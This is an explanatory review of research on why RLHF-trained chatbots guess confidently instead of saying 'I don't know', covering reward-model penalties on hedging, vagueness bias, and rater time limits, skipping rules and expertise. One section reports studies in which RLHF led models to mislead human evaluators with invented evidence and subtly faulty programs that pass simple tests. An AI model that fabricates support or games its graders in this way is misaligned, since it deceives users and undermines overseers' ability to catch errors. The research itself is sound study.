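Psychologists found something similar with human advisers well before chatbots. In *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility*, Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007) had people judge witnesses who sounded more or less confident. In the version described in The Psychologist, the British Psychological Society's magazine, two witnesses testified about a car accident. People at first found the confident one more credible. They then learned that both witnesses had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day, though only the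 confident one had been sure, and they now found the unconfident one more credible.

MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney explain this by saying that people with no other information about a speaker take confidence as a sign that the speaker is likely to be right, which is often reasonable. Once people see how the speaker's confidence relates to accuracy, they judge credibility by that relation instead of by confidence or accuracy alone.

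On this account, raters trust a chatbot because they haven't seen one of its confident claims turn out to be false, not because they are especially gullible. A single exposed error might be enough to make them more sceptical of that chatbot. It is less clear whether they would then give abstentions more credit, because the unconfident witness in these experiments still testified rather than declining to answer.

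### People often accept uncertain advice

Research on forecasts seems to give less reason to avoid hedging. *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2018) reports 11 studies in which 4,806 participants received advice and then predicted an uncertain event. The events included baseball games, and the researchers varied the adviser's confidence separately from the certainty of the advice, according to Chicago Booth Review's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* (2020). One adviser might begin a prediction with "I am not sure, but", while another might confidently give the Chicago Cubs a 57% chance of winning.

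Participants gave lower ratings to advisers who said they weren't sure, but not to those who gave probabilities or ranges, or who called one result more likely than another. When choosing between two advisers, most picked the one who gave uncertain advice over the one who made a definite prediction. However, participants disliked it when an otherwise confident adviser added "probably".

In later experiments, Gaertig and Simmons (2023) let people choose between their own forecast and an adviser's. In all but one study, people were at least somewhat more likely to choose the adviser's forecast when it came with a confidence interval (a range that probably contains the true value), though some of these differences were not statistically significant.

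An adviser who gives the Cubs a 57% chance of winning a baseball game may know as much as anyone can, because nobody knows the outcome in advance. PGGB, by contrast, has a definite meaning, so an AI that is unsure of it reveals a gap in its own knowledge. The adviser who says "I am not sure" is the closest match to that AI, and participants rated that adviser lower. A probability, like a good hedge, also gives the listener information they can use, which an abstention does not.

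Palmeira and Heath (2025), in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, found that reflective thinkers see moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones. The effect disappeared when the situation was highly certain. If a question with a settled answer counts as such a situation, choosing more reflective raters might do little to raise the ratings of abstentions on factual questions.

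### Where abstaining helps, or at least does no harm

The experiments so far either had no abstentions or asked how satisfied people were with them. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) looked at whether people take later advice from an AI that sometimes abstains. Their 455 participants made eight decisions about personal finance, such as choosing a credit card. Each time, they picked an option, saw the AI's advice and could then change their choice.

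The AI always advised one group, but it showed the other group "No advice available" on two of the middle four decisions. The researchers had told this second group that the AI would advise only when its input was likely to help, but they chose the two decisions at random. On the last two decisions, both groups received the same kind of advice, which was always sound.

Among the roughly 30% of participants who rated their own financial skill highest, the AI's abstaining raised the share who switched to its recommendation from 38.2% to 53.3%. Among the others, the share fell from 73.4% to 68.1%, a drop that could be due to chance. The difference between the two groups' responses was statistically significant, but Wolczynski and colleagues found no such pattern when they used participants' actual accuracy instead of their self-rated skill.

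For the self-rated experts, the main effect of the AI's abstaining was to prevent a drop in how often they accepted its advice. When their first choice was wrong, experts whose AI always advised them accepted its advice 57% of the time early on and 41% later. Those whose AI sometimes abstained went from 61% to 67%. Wolczynski and colleagues attribute this to mental effort, because a confident person has to weigh every piece of advice against their own opinion, and abstentions give them a rest. The experts did report less effort when the AI abstained, but the estimated effect of that reduction was only about 2 percentage points, so most of the 15-point difference is unexplained.

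Greater trust in the AI doesn't seem to explain this. The experts expressed about the same confidence in its recommendations whether or not it abstained. Similarly, participants in the TruthfulQA experiment did not think a chatbot that sometimes declined gave more accurate answers. People may be more comfortable with an adviser that sometimes declines without inferring that its answers are better.

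These results go against the idea that abstaining always puts people off, but the participants had already made a first choice, which they could keep when the AI abstained. A person who asks what PGGB stands for usually has no first choice to keep. That person is more like the participants with low confidence in their own skill, who got no measurable benefit from abstentions.

The most favourable reactions to "I don't know" come from professionals using a specialised tool. In *Learning from AVA*, Karnatak, Chatila and colleagues (2026) studied AVA, a chatbot that answers questions from a library of more than 4,000 World Bank reports and cites the page for each claim. When the reports don't support an answer, AVA says it doesn't know, briefly explains why and suggests how to rephrase the question. More than 2,200 people in 116 countries used it, and the researchers interviewed 20 of them.

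Most of the interviewees welcomed the abstentions. One took them as proof that AVA "does not fabricate", though an abstention can't prove that. Another said that "I don't know" was "half of the answer", because a gap in the World Bank's reports can point to a subject that needs research. Others reworded their questions when AVA abstained. Two saw abstentions as a limitation of the tool, and one of them said they would go back to Google if AVA kept abstaining. Another found a bare "I don't know" rude and would have liked AVA to ask "do you mean?"

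These interviews and the satisfaction scores measure different things. An interviewee who prefers "I don't know" to a fabricated answer is comparing an abstention with something they know is fabricated. The participants who rated false answers at 3.0 were not told the answers were false, and neither is a rater who sees "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth" beside an abstention.

AVA's users also had more reason to care whether an answer was right than raters, who don't have to use the answers they rate. The users were drafting policy papers and preparing for meetings at the United Nations, where an invented statistic could embarrass them in front of colleagues. They could also click on citations to check the answers.

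## How does the raters' preference reach the trained model?

Participants in the TruthfulQA experiment were more satisfied with false answers than with abstentions. In RLHF, such a preference has to pass through the preference data and the reward model before it reaches the chatbot, and researchers have looked for a bias against doubt at each of these stages. They mostly studied hedges and stated confidence, which are imperfect stand-ins for abstentions because they come with an answer.

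### A faint pattern in the comparisons

Zhou and colleagues searched four public sets of preference data for hedges and emphatic phrases. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the chosen ones. Emphatic wording was also slightly more common in rejected texts, at 2.95% against 2.72%. When the researchers compared the styles in pairs, hedged texts won 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than emphatic ones. They concluded that raters were biased against doubt rather than in favour of certainty.

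Hedging only weakly predicts rejection. In a set with equal numbers of chosen and rejected texts, about 53% of the hedged texts would be rejected ones.

The raters' tendency to reject hedged answers may not be a bias. In another part of the study, nine language models from 2023 answered multiple-choice questions, and 53% of their emphatic answers were right, compared with 32% of their hedged ones. If we draw one answer of each kind at random and only one is right, it will be the emphatic one about 70% of the time. A rater who knew every answer would therefore reject hedged answers like these far more often than the raters in the preference data did. The texts in those datasets may have been quite different, but we can't tell from the counts alone whether the raters disliked doubt or preferred correct answers.

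### Reward models apply a much larger penalty

Zhou and colleagues then tested an open reward model from OpenAssistant that had learned from these four datasets. They gave it questions about capital cities, each followed by only the opening words of a response. Plain openings such as "It's" scored 4.03 on average, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. In a standard reward model, the difference of 5.89 between plain and hedged openings would mean that raters pick the plain one with probability

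1 / (1 + e^(−5.89)) ≈ 0.997.

The raters' actual preference was much weaker than that. But a response that stops after "I think it's" is unusual, and the model may score complete answers differently.

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested the same reward model and four newer ones on complete answers. The questions had known answers and included school mathematics and MMLU, a large set of exam questions. They tested each answer in a plain version ("The answer is...") and a hedged one ("I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is..."). They argue that a good reward model should rank the plain right answer first, then the hedged right answer, the hedged wrong answer and the plain wrong answer. OpenAI ranks outcomes in the same order, with "no answer" in the middle.

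The reward models reversed the bottom of this ranking, usually scoring a wrong answer higher without hedging than with it. Skywork-Llama-8B, which then led a public leaderboard of reward models, scored the hedged version higher for only 0.7% of the wrong answers in mathematics. The one exception was a model from the Allen Institute for AI, which favoured hedged wrong answers 62.6% of the time on one of the four question sets.

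The penalty was often large enough that the models ranked an unhedged wrong answer above a hedged right one. When only the right answer was hedged, the models' accuracy at picking it fell by 22.6 percentage points on average. The last column of the table shows the loss in accuracy after a correction that Fein and colleagues devised.

| Reward model | Accuracy lost when the right answer is hedged (points) | Loss after correction (points) |
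|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 9.4 | −3.6 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 30.6 | −1.5 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.1 | 1.8 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 22.6 | 0.5 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 27.1 | 0.8 |

The OpenAssistant model, which had reacted so strongly to the bare openings, had the smallest penalty of the five.

For the three Skywork models, the penalty for hedging depended little on whether the model ranked the answers correctly. On MMLU, Skywork-Llama-8B scored the plain version of the right answer above the hedged version on 99.7% of the questions it ranked correctly and 98.6% of those it ranked incorrectly. The difference was larger for the Allen Institute's model on the question set where it had favoured hedged wrong answers. There it scored the plain version of the right answer higher on 84.6% of the questions it ranked correctly, but on only 23.5% of those it ranked incorrectly.

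### Taking the penalty out again

The correction works inside the reward model. Before the model computes a score, it represents the question and response as a long list of numbers, h. Fein and colleagues averaged these lists over hedged answers and over plain answers, and subtracted one average from the other. The difference, scaled to length 1, is a direction p that roughly stands for "this response is hedged". They then replaced h with

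h − (p · h)p,

which removes the part of h that lies along p, and let the model compute its score from what was left. This required no retraining.

The penalty almost disappeared, and average accuracy on RewardBench2, a general test of reward models, stayed at 70.1%. The corrected models were generally better at telling justified hedges from unjustified ones. On MMLU, Skywork-Llama-8B now scored the plain version of the right answer higher than the hedged version for 65.4% of the questions it had ranked correctly, but only 33.7% of those it had ranked incorrectly. The reward model evidently had some information about which answers were doubtful, but a blanket penalty on hedging had masked it.

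The result is sensitive to how much is removed, though. In a related test, the answers came with a label of low, medium or high confidence. Removing the full component raised the correlation between Skywork-Qwen-8B's preferred label and its correctness from 0.18 to 0.39, but removing one and a half times as much reduced the correlation to almost zero.

Fein and colleagues did not train a chatbot with the corrected scores, so how much its answers would change is unknown. They also did not test abstentions. Once the penalty is gone, the reward model can assess the claim in a hedged answer, but "I don't know" contains no claim to assess, so the reward model would need some indication of whether the chatbot could have answered.

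### Vague answers do better than doubtful ones

A chatbot can also avoid committing itself by being vague. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write two answers to each of 100 questions, mostly about research on language technology. One answer went into detail on a few points, while the other touched on many points without saying much about any. Four reward models scored the vague answer higher about 61% of the time, and their rankings differed from the human verdict on more than half of the pairs.

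Three of the researchers gave the human verdicts, because the questions required specialist knowledge. They could recognise an empty answer, and they knew what the study was about. Ordinary raters might have liked the vague answers as much as the reward models did. But vagueness had about the same relationship to the chosen response in the reward models' training data as in the researchers' judgments, which suggests that some of the preference came from the reward models themselves.

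Bharadwaj and colleagues suspect that vague statements escape criticism because they are hard to prove wrong. If so, a rater who can't check facts has even less to object to in a vague answer than in a false one. A chatbot that can't say what PGGB stands for could then get a good rating by calling it "a versatile framework used across several areas of research", which avoids both admitting ignorance and risking a false expansion.

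The researchers also reduced this preference through training. They took pairs in which neither response was vague, made the rejected one vaguer, and trained the reward models to keep favouring the other. The models then chose vague answers about 30 percentage points less often and disagreed with the human verdicts about 23 points less often.

### From the reward model to the chatbot

In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) looked for the bias in trained chatbots by asking models to answer common-sense questions and state their confidence from 0 to 10. Models trained only to imitate example answers gave a wide range of scores. The corresponding models that were also trained on preferences mostly gave scores near 10.

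To find out why, the researchers attached random confidence scores to responses and had reward models rate them. When two copies of a response differed only in the confidence score, the reward models consistently rated the high-confidence copy higher, whether the response was good or bad. Preference data rarely contain such scores, as Leng and colleagues point out, so the reward models probably didn't learn the preference from raters' reactions to them. The reward models may have generalised from confident wording, or the preference may have come from the language models they were built on.

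The evidence for the next step is stronger, because Leng and colleagues changed the reward model and measured the effect on the chatbot. They trained the reward model further, so that it scored high confidence above low confidence on responses that had won their comparison, and low above high on responses that had lost. Chatbots trained with this adjusted reward model stated confidence that matched their accuracy better than chatbots trained with the original on the same prompts. The reward model's bias must therefore cause some of the chatbot's overconfidence.

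The gains were moderate. For one model on school mathematics, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy was 6.44 percentage points smaller than after ordinary RLHF, and accuracy was 2.73 points higher.

Another version of the correction leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its output during training. If r is the score of a response without its confidence statement, m is a running average of recent scores and s is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1, the chatbot receives

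r + 2(r − m)(s − 0.5).

A response that scores one point above average earns a bonus of 0.8 if the chatbot states 90% confidence and loses 0.8 if it states 10%. For a response one point below average, the signs reverse, so sounding unsure raises the reward.

Leng and colleagues present it as an advantage that neither method needs an answer key. But without one, the chatbot learns to be confident about responses the reward model scores highly, whether or not they are true. If raters who don't know genomics tend to approve of "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", either method could teach the chatbot to state it with high confidence.

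### When training makes errors harder to catch

Raters may also get worse at spotting errors as the chatbot learns what they approve of. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had people judge a model's output from before and after RLHF. In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long text and argued for its choice. Evaluators had the text in front of them and three minutes to judge each argument. In the programming task, the model wrote a program to solve a puzzle, and evaluators had ten minutes to judge it.

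The researchers took one training reward from a reward model trained on people's ratings of such arguments, and another from a reward model trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two chatbots. For programming, they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

| Task and training reward | Wrong outputs approved before RLHF | Wrong outputs approved after RLHF |
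|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

False approvals rose by 24.1 percentage points in the first reading condition and by 18.3 points in programming, while the share of correct outputs barely changed. In the small model of the rater, the error detection rate for that reading condition fell from 59% to 35%. Counting both kinds of mistake, the evaluators now did worse than a coin toss and were wrong 58.5% of the time.

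The evaluators put in as much effort after RLHF as before. They used the full three minutes on the reading task both times and spent slightly longer on programs written after RLHF, but the model's output had become harder to fault. Before RLHF, the model sometimes argued for one answer and ended up defending the other. Afterwards, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence more convincing. One faulty program passed all four tests that an evaluator wrote for it but only 26.8% of the full set.

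The time limits applied only to the evaluation, so rushed raters did not teach the model to mislead them. The people who rated the arguments for training had no time limit, and the programming reward came from automatic tests.

Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on whether each output was correct. Accuracy rose, and false approvals increased much less than under the imperfect rewards. This suggests that the flaws in those rewards, rather than reinforcement learning itself, caused the larger increase.

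### What the model and its grader could see

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the reading experiment was stranger than the original paper had suggested. The reward model never saw the texts that the questions were about. The model being trained saw only the first 482 tokens (words or parts of words) of texts that averaged about 5,000. According to GPT-4o, about 86% to 88% of the questions could not be answered from the shortened texts. When Chandna and colleagues reran the experiment with the Chatbot Arena reward, the trained models picked the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

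They then repeated that condition, but gave both models the full text, used a newer language model and allowed room to reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as the reward went up, and the model no longer gained reward at the expense of accuracy.

When Chandna and colleagues left out the same text again but kept their other changes, the model learned to do little better than chance. Its accuracy did not fall as the reward rose, so the missing text can't be the whole explanation for the original result. The model's errors could still have become more convincing, but Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human evaluation needed to measure this. They also did not rerun the other reading condition or the programming task, where the code had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions.

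The original researchers defended the design in a reply published with *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong. They said they had withheld the text from the reward model on purpose, to imitate people who have no time to check a long article, and that cutting off long inputs is common in popular training software. That may be so, but the paper had presented its set-up as standard practice without mentioning either restriction. The experiment is weak evidence about how often ordinary RLHF produces misleading models.

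The accident is more interesting for the question of abstention. On most of the questions, a model that didn't know the answer had to convince a grader that couldn't check it. The right response would have been "I can't tell from this extract", but the model had to choose A or B. It learned to support its guesses with made-up evidence. This is the PGGB situation in an extreme form, with the abstaining response removed. The experiment therefore can't show whether the model would have guessed if abstaining had been allowed. The repair gave the text to both the model and the grader, so we don't know how much each change contributed.

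### Is the raters' ignorance to blame?

Raters who disliked doubt could have caused the reward models' behaviour even if they had known every answer. Well-informed raters with no such dislike could have caused it too. If hedged answers in the training data were more often wrong, these raters would have rejected them for their errors, and the reward model might have learned to penalise the hedge itself. It would then score a hedged answer below the same answer without the hedge. The pattern that Fein and colleagues found could therefore come from raters who did not know the answers, raters who disliked doubt, or raters who correctly rejected wrong answers.

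Pretraining, in which a model learns to predict ordinary text, is a less likely source of the chatbots' confident style. Zhou and colleagues compared GPT-3 and Llama 2 models at different stages of training. Only the models that had gone through RLHF used emphatic phrases more often than hedges. The pretrained models used hedges more often, as did a GPT-3 model trained on instructions but not with RLHF. The companies' released models may have differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't prove that RLHF was responsible. It also doesn't rule out that reward models inherit some of their preferences from pretraining.

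Accuracy-only benchmarks give developers another reason to build models that guess, as Kalai and colleagues argue. Wen and colleagues used this kind of scoring in the version of their experiment that rewarded correct outputs, but it did far less to make the model's errors convincing. Accuracy-only scoring can therefore explain why a model guesses. The guesses become persuasive partly because the grader can't tell right from wrong, although the missing text makes the evidence for this less secure than it first appeared.

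The reading-task model that Wen and colleagues trained on ratings of arguments provides the closest test of raters who do not know the answer. Those raters could not read the whole text either, though they had other aids for checking the arguments. But Wen and colleagues did not train a matching model on ratings from people who had read the whole text, and their model had no option to abstain.

In a direct test, researchers would give two groups of raters the same questions and responses, including real abstentions, and tell only one group the right answers. They would then train a reward model on each group's choices, and a chatbot on each reward model. If the raters' ignorance is the main problem, the chatbot trained on the informed group's choices should abstain more often than the other chatbot on questions it would get wrong, and no more often on the rest. If raters simply dislike getting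 no answer, both chatbots should guess about equally often.

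## Do more time, search tools or permission to pass help a rater who does not know?

That test needs someone to supply the right answers, which is expensive. It would be cheaper for developers to give raters more time, let them search the web, or let them pass on questions they can't judge. A search engine would probably be enough for PGGB, but many errors are harder to catch.

### What raters catch when they can search

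Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, had 475 people recruited online judge the accuracy of 1,918 sentences from real responses by Gemini, Google's chatbot, using whatever they could find on the web. High-quality raters had already labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate. Individual online recruits matched those labels 75.1% of the time, and the majority vote on each sentence matched them 80.6% of the time.

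The damage done by a rater who is right 75% of the time depends on which mistakes the rater makes. Suppose 70% of a chatbot's answers are correct. A rater who catches 40% of the errors and wrongly rejects 10% of the correct answers is right 75% of the time. In the small model of the rater, with half credit for abstentions, guessing then scores higher on average than abstaining, however unsure the AI is. A rater who catches 75% of the errors and wrongly rejects 25% of the correct answers is also right 75% of the time, but leaves the answer threshold at 0.5, where it should be. Because both raters have the same overall accuracy, a developer has to measure both error rates.

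Searching may also change what the rater thinks of the abstention. A rater who finds the meaning of PGGB in ten seconds may feel that the chatbot should have known it, even if the chatbot couldn't search. A failed search is hard to interpret, because the question may have no answer or the rater may have searched badly.

### How long a proper check takes

Jain and colleagues' raters got through about 25 sentences an hour. Raters who do this for a living may have much less time. In September 2025, the Guardian interviewed ten current and former workers at GlobalLogic, which supplies raters to Google, for a report that Casilli (2025) reposted in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)*. One rater said her time limit for each task had shrunk from 30 minutes to 15, in which she had to read, fact-check and rate responses of about 500 words each. At 25 sentences an hour,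 she could get through about six in that time, but a 500-word response probably has around 25. Another worker was first told that quality mattered more than speed, but two months later a supervisor told her to "just get the numbers done".

Bloomberg found that raters of Bard, Gemini's predecessor, sometimes had even less time, as little as three minutes per response, according to Popular Science's *Google's AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and 'scared'*. Wen and colleagues also allowed evaluators three minutes in their reading task.

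Having less time mainly lowers the share of errors that raters catch, since abstentions are easy to spot even in a hurry. More time should therefore help, but Jain and colleagues didn't vary it, so a developer can't use their results to estimate how many more errors raters would catch with an extra ten minutes.

### Showing raters the evidence but not the verdict

An AI tool can do some of the searching. Jain and colleagues trained a model to split a sentence into claims, search the web for each one, pick out relevant quotations, and reason to a verdict. They ran it 50 times on each sentence and took the most common verdict. The tool's confidence was the share of valid runs that agreed with that verdict.

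The tool was right 87.7% of the time, well above the human majority vote. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 0.62 or lower, it was right only 60.5% of the time, while the human majority was right 71.3% of the time. Using the human verdict on those sentences and the tool's verdict on the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, a gain of about 30 sentences. The researchers chose the 0.62 cut-off because it was among the best for this same set, so the gain might be slightly smaller on a new set.

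They then tried ten ways of showing the tool's work to the people who judged the uncertain sentences. Raters who saw the tool's explanation, verdict and confidence relied on it too much. Search results and quotations alone helped them when the tool was right and did no harm when it was wrong. With this kind of help, the combined accuracy rose to 91.3%. But as raters gained practice, even the quotations stopped helping, and the forms of help that pushed them towards a verdict made them less accurate.

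Some raters already use AI without permission. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reported that contractors on OpenAI projects must not use AI for their work and that several had lost their jobs for doing so. One contractor said they saw people using it "all the time". If a rater secretly asks a chatbot which response is better, the developer mistakes an unknown model's judgment for a human one. The same kind of help misled Jain and colleagues' raters.

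### Google tells its raters not to skip

Until December 2024, GlobalLogic's raters could skip a Gemini prompt if they lacked the expertise to rate it, for example in coding or mathematics. Google then changed the rule, according to internal guidelines that TechCrunch saw. Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* quotes the new instruction: "You should not skip prompts that require specialized domain knowledge." Raters now had to rate the parts they understood and note that they didn't know the field. They could still skip a prompt if much of the information was missing, or if it contained harmful content that required a special consent form. One contractor objected that the point of skipping had been to pass the task to someone better qualified.

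Google told Engadget that raters also give useful feedback on style and format. It said their ratings help measure how well its systems work but don't directly affect its algorithms. A spokesperson added that the change shouldn't necessarily affect Gemini's accuracy, because raters were to judge only what they understood.

A person who knows no genetics can still notice that a response contradicts itself or ignores half the question. But in the PGGB case, what this person can understand favours the wrong response. The false expansion is fluent and answers the user's question, while "I don't know what PGGB stands for" does not answer it. The rater's note could correct for this, but only if the developer stores it with the rating and uses it, and ordinary preference data have no place for such a note.

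Raters may not have been free to rate only what they understood. Nine months after the change, a GlobalLogic rater told the Guardian that he had recently received one query on astrophysics and another on mathematics. He said he had "no knowledge" of them but still had to check the accuracy. Google again replied that ratings are one of many data points and don't directly affect its models. Even if ratings are used only for measurement, a developer who uses them to compare two versions of a chatbot may keep the one that guesses more.

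### Seeing an answer makes people less willing to pass

Restoring the right to skip would help only if raters recognised when they didn't know enough. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) gives reason to doubt that they would. In five experiments, the researchers asked 3,132 people six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. Participants could always decline, and the researchers counted blank replies as declining but tentative guesses like "green?" as answers.

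Some participants had no AI. Others could ask Step 3.5 Flash, a model that almost always got these questions wrong, or saw its earlier answers. In the final experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically. In some groups, participants earned 10 cents for each correct answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and earned nothing for declining.

| Experiment | Money at stake | Declined, no AI | Declined, AI available |
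|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | No | 36% | 6% |
| 1b | No | 44% | 3% |
| 2 | No | 17% | 1% |
| 2 | Yes | 21% | 2% |
| 3 | No | 32% | 2% |
| 3 | Yes | 41% | 8% |
| 4 (AI answer always shown) | No | 35% | 1% |
| 4 (AI answer always shown) | Yes | 39% | 7% |

With no money at stake, people answered correctly 27.5% of the time without AI and 9.2% of the time with it. The AI must have led some people away from correct answers they would otherwise have given. It also made people far more confident. In the second experiment, the only one that measured confidence, average confidence with no money at stake was 29.6 out of 100 without AI and 75.9 with it.

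Payment made people somewhat more careful. In the third experiment, they asked the AI about 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3, declined more often and got more answers right. At these payments, answering was worthwhile only if the chance of being right was above 50%. People with AI declined 8% of the time, were right 16% of the time and were wrong the other 76%, so they still lost an average of about 36 cents over six questions. People without AI lost about 3 cents.

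Marcoccia and colleagues chose questions that the AI would get wrong so that following it could not be a sensible shortcut. If the AI were more reliable, some of the drop in "I don't know" answers would be an improvement, because people would have good reason to think they now had the answer. Nobody has tested whether people's willingness to decline falls as far with a more reliable AI.

These participants were answering questions rather than grading answers, but a rater nearly always has an AI's answer on the screen, much like the people in the fourth experiment. Someone who would have passed on the question "What does PGGB stand for?" may feel able to judge the answer once they see "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth". The effect could well be weaker for raters, since their job is to look for mistakes, and a rival response that admits ignorance might remind them of their own ignorance.

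A simple precaution is to show raters the question first and ask whether they could judge an answer to it. Jain and colleagues cite earlier research in which people over-relied on an AI's advice less when they had to make an initial decision before seeing it.

### Passing empties the data where abstention matters most

If raters pass whenever they should, the labels they still give are more accurate, but few of them concern difficult subjects. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 comparisons between an answer and an abstention, 800 are on everyday questions and 200 on specialist ones. The AI's answer is right 90% of the time on everyday questions and 30% of the time on specialist ones, and the abstention should win whenever the answer is wrong. Raters know enough to judge 95% of the everyday comparisons but only 20% of the specialist ones, and they judge all of these correctly.

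| What raters do when they don't know | Specialist comparisons with a label | Abstention wins among these | Abstention wins among all labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| They find out the answer | 200 | 70% | 22% |
| They pass | 40 | 70% | 13% |
| They trust the answer | 200 | 14% | 10% |

Passing is better than trusting the answer, because the specialist labels that remain are right. But they make up only 40 of the 800 remaining labels, and abstentions win much less often in the data as a whole than they should. A reward model trained on these data may learn that answers usually beat abstentions and apply that to specialist questions, where the opposite is true.

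The developer could count each remaining specialist label five times to restore the balance. That works only if the 40 comparisons resemble the 160 that are missing, and they probably don't. Raters are more likely to keep the easier specialist questions, on which the AI also does better. Some raters who keep the harder ones will be overestimating their knowledge, so their labels may be worse than the table assumes.

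Discouraging raters from passing hides their lack of knowledge without fixing it. Jain and colleagues asked raters to try not to skip a sentence or choose "Can't confidently assess", and scored the latter as incorrect. This is understandable when the aim is to measure accuracy, but it encourages raters to guess, just as accuracy-only benchmarks encourage chatbots to guess.

### Recording doubt without losing the label

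Raters can also give a verdict and mark it as doubtful. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025) used this method in *VeriTrail* while building a test for software that detects unsupported claims. They had an AI answer questions about news stories and split its answers into 560 claims. Four freelance raters checked every claim against nine or ten articles, and one of the researchers checked the claims against the full collection. Each rater chose a label, such as "All parts are supported", and could tick a separate column if they felt unsure. In the instructions, the researchers told the freelancers that ticking this column was valuable and that they would not be penalised for it.

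The researchers measured agreement among the five with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. Alpha was 0.49 overall, 0.68 for the 56% of claims that nobody had flagged, and 0.38 for those that at least one person had flagged. They note a similar gap, 0.55 versus 0.21, in an earlier fact-checking dataset.

The flags therefore identify the labels that most need a second look, with little extra work and no gaps in the data. They don't show which label is right. When Metropolitansky and Larson reviewed the disagreements, they found that some came from plain mistakes and others from reasonable differences in how people read the claim or the evidence. A specialist can correct the mistakes, but when both readings are reasonable, the specialist's may be no better than the rater's.

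These raters also had the relevant articles in front of them, so their doubts were mostly about how to interpret a text. A rater without such articles may feel no doubt about a false expansion of PGGB. The way a company handles disagreement can also remove signs of doubt. A GlobalLogic worker told the Guardian that when two raters disagreed, they had to meet and reach consensus, and the more domineering one bullied the other into changing their answer. Both raters then appear in the data as confident and in agreement.

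### Sending the question to someone better placed

Metropolitansky and Larson used the majority label for 81% of claims. For the rest, which the freelancers couldn't settle, they used the label of the researcher, who could search the full collection. Some of these claims needed evidence that the freelancers had never seen, so more time with the same articles would not have helped.

A developer could apply the same idea to ratings of abstentions. Let q₁ be the chance that the current rater's label is right, q₂ the chance that the next rater's would be, V the value of having a right label instead of a wrong one, and c the extra cost. Sending the item on is worthwhile when

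(q₂ − q₁)V > c.

GlobalLogic's wages give a rough idea of what it costs to pass a task to a specialist. The Guardian reported that they started at $16 an hour for generalists and $21 for "super raters", a group that included small teams with highly specialised knowledge. A 15-minute task would then cost $4 or $5.25 in wages. Suppose a generalist has a 50% chance of labelling a specialist question correctly and the right super rater has an 80% chance. If the generalist passes before starting, the extra cost is $1.25, and passing is worthwhile if a correct label is worth more than about $4.17. If the generalist passes after spending the full 15 minutes, the extra cost is $5.25, and a correct label must be worth more than $17.50. This is another reason to ask raters about their knowledge before they see the responses.

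The next rater can also be an AI tool that searches the web. Jain and colleagues' totals imply that their tool was right about 92% of the time on the sentences where it was confident, compared with about 82% for the human majority. Sending those sentences to people would have made the labels worse, but sending the uncertain ones improved them. It is therefore sensible for the tool to check every flagged item first and pass only its uncertain cases to a specialist, along with the quotations it found but not its verdict. However, a tool built on the same model as the chatbot may share its false beliefs and confirm them with high confidence.

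If the specialist can't settle an item either, the developer should leave it out of the comparisons rather than favor the answer over declining by default. A running count of these items by topic would show where the reward model has little to learn from.

The rule also needs a check on raters who never flag anything, since people who wrongly believe they know the answer won't ask for help. The developer can send specialists a random sample of unflagged items and use their verdicts to estimate the raters' error detection rate and false alarm rate for each topic. If raters miss most errors in genomics even when they feel sure, every genomics question should go to a specialist.

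## Do experts and expert panels judge better?

Sending every genomics question to a specialist only helps if the specialist is usually right. *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (Yan, Lou and colleagues, 2024) reports that human raters agreed with domain experts about 70% of the time, and AI raters of that period agreed with the experts about 64% of the time. Experts would therefore change many of the ratings. Finding out whether those changes are improvements requires testing the experts, which is awkward because researchers usually treat experts' labels as the correct answers.

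### Planted errors in the experts' own fields

Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *DeepFact*. They recruited PhD students in fields such as public health and control theory, each with at least one peer-reviewed first-author paper on the subject they would judge. Each student wrote six research questions on that subject, and AI research agents answered them with long reports. The student then picked the three reports they felt most confident checking and judged about 40 claims from each. The test covered 15 reports, so it probably involved only five students.

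About a quarter of the claims were hidden tests. To make a false claim, the researchers altered a real sentence from a report. In one, they swapped the findings of two papers on antibiotic resistance. In another, they changed the frequency of a resistance gene from about one in 1,000 bacterial cells to one in 300. This way, they only had to confirm that their change had introduced an error, rather than verify the whole report. For true claims, they chose narrow statements with a citation, had a language model check that the source supported each one, and then checked it themselves. They aimed for one supported claim to every four unsupported ones, and ended up with 23 supported claims and 120 altered ones.

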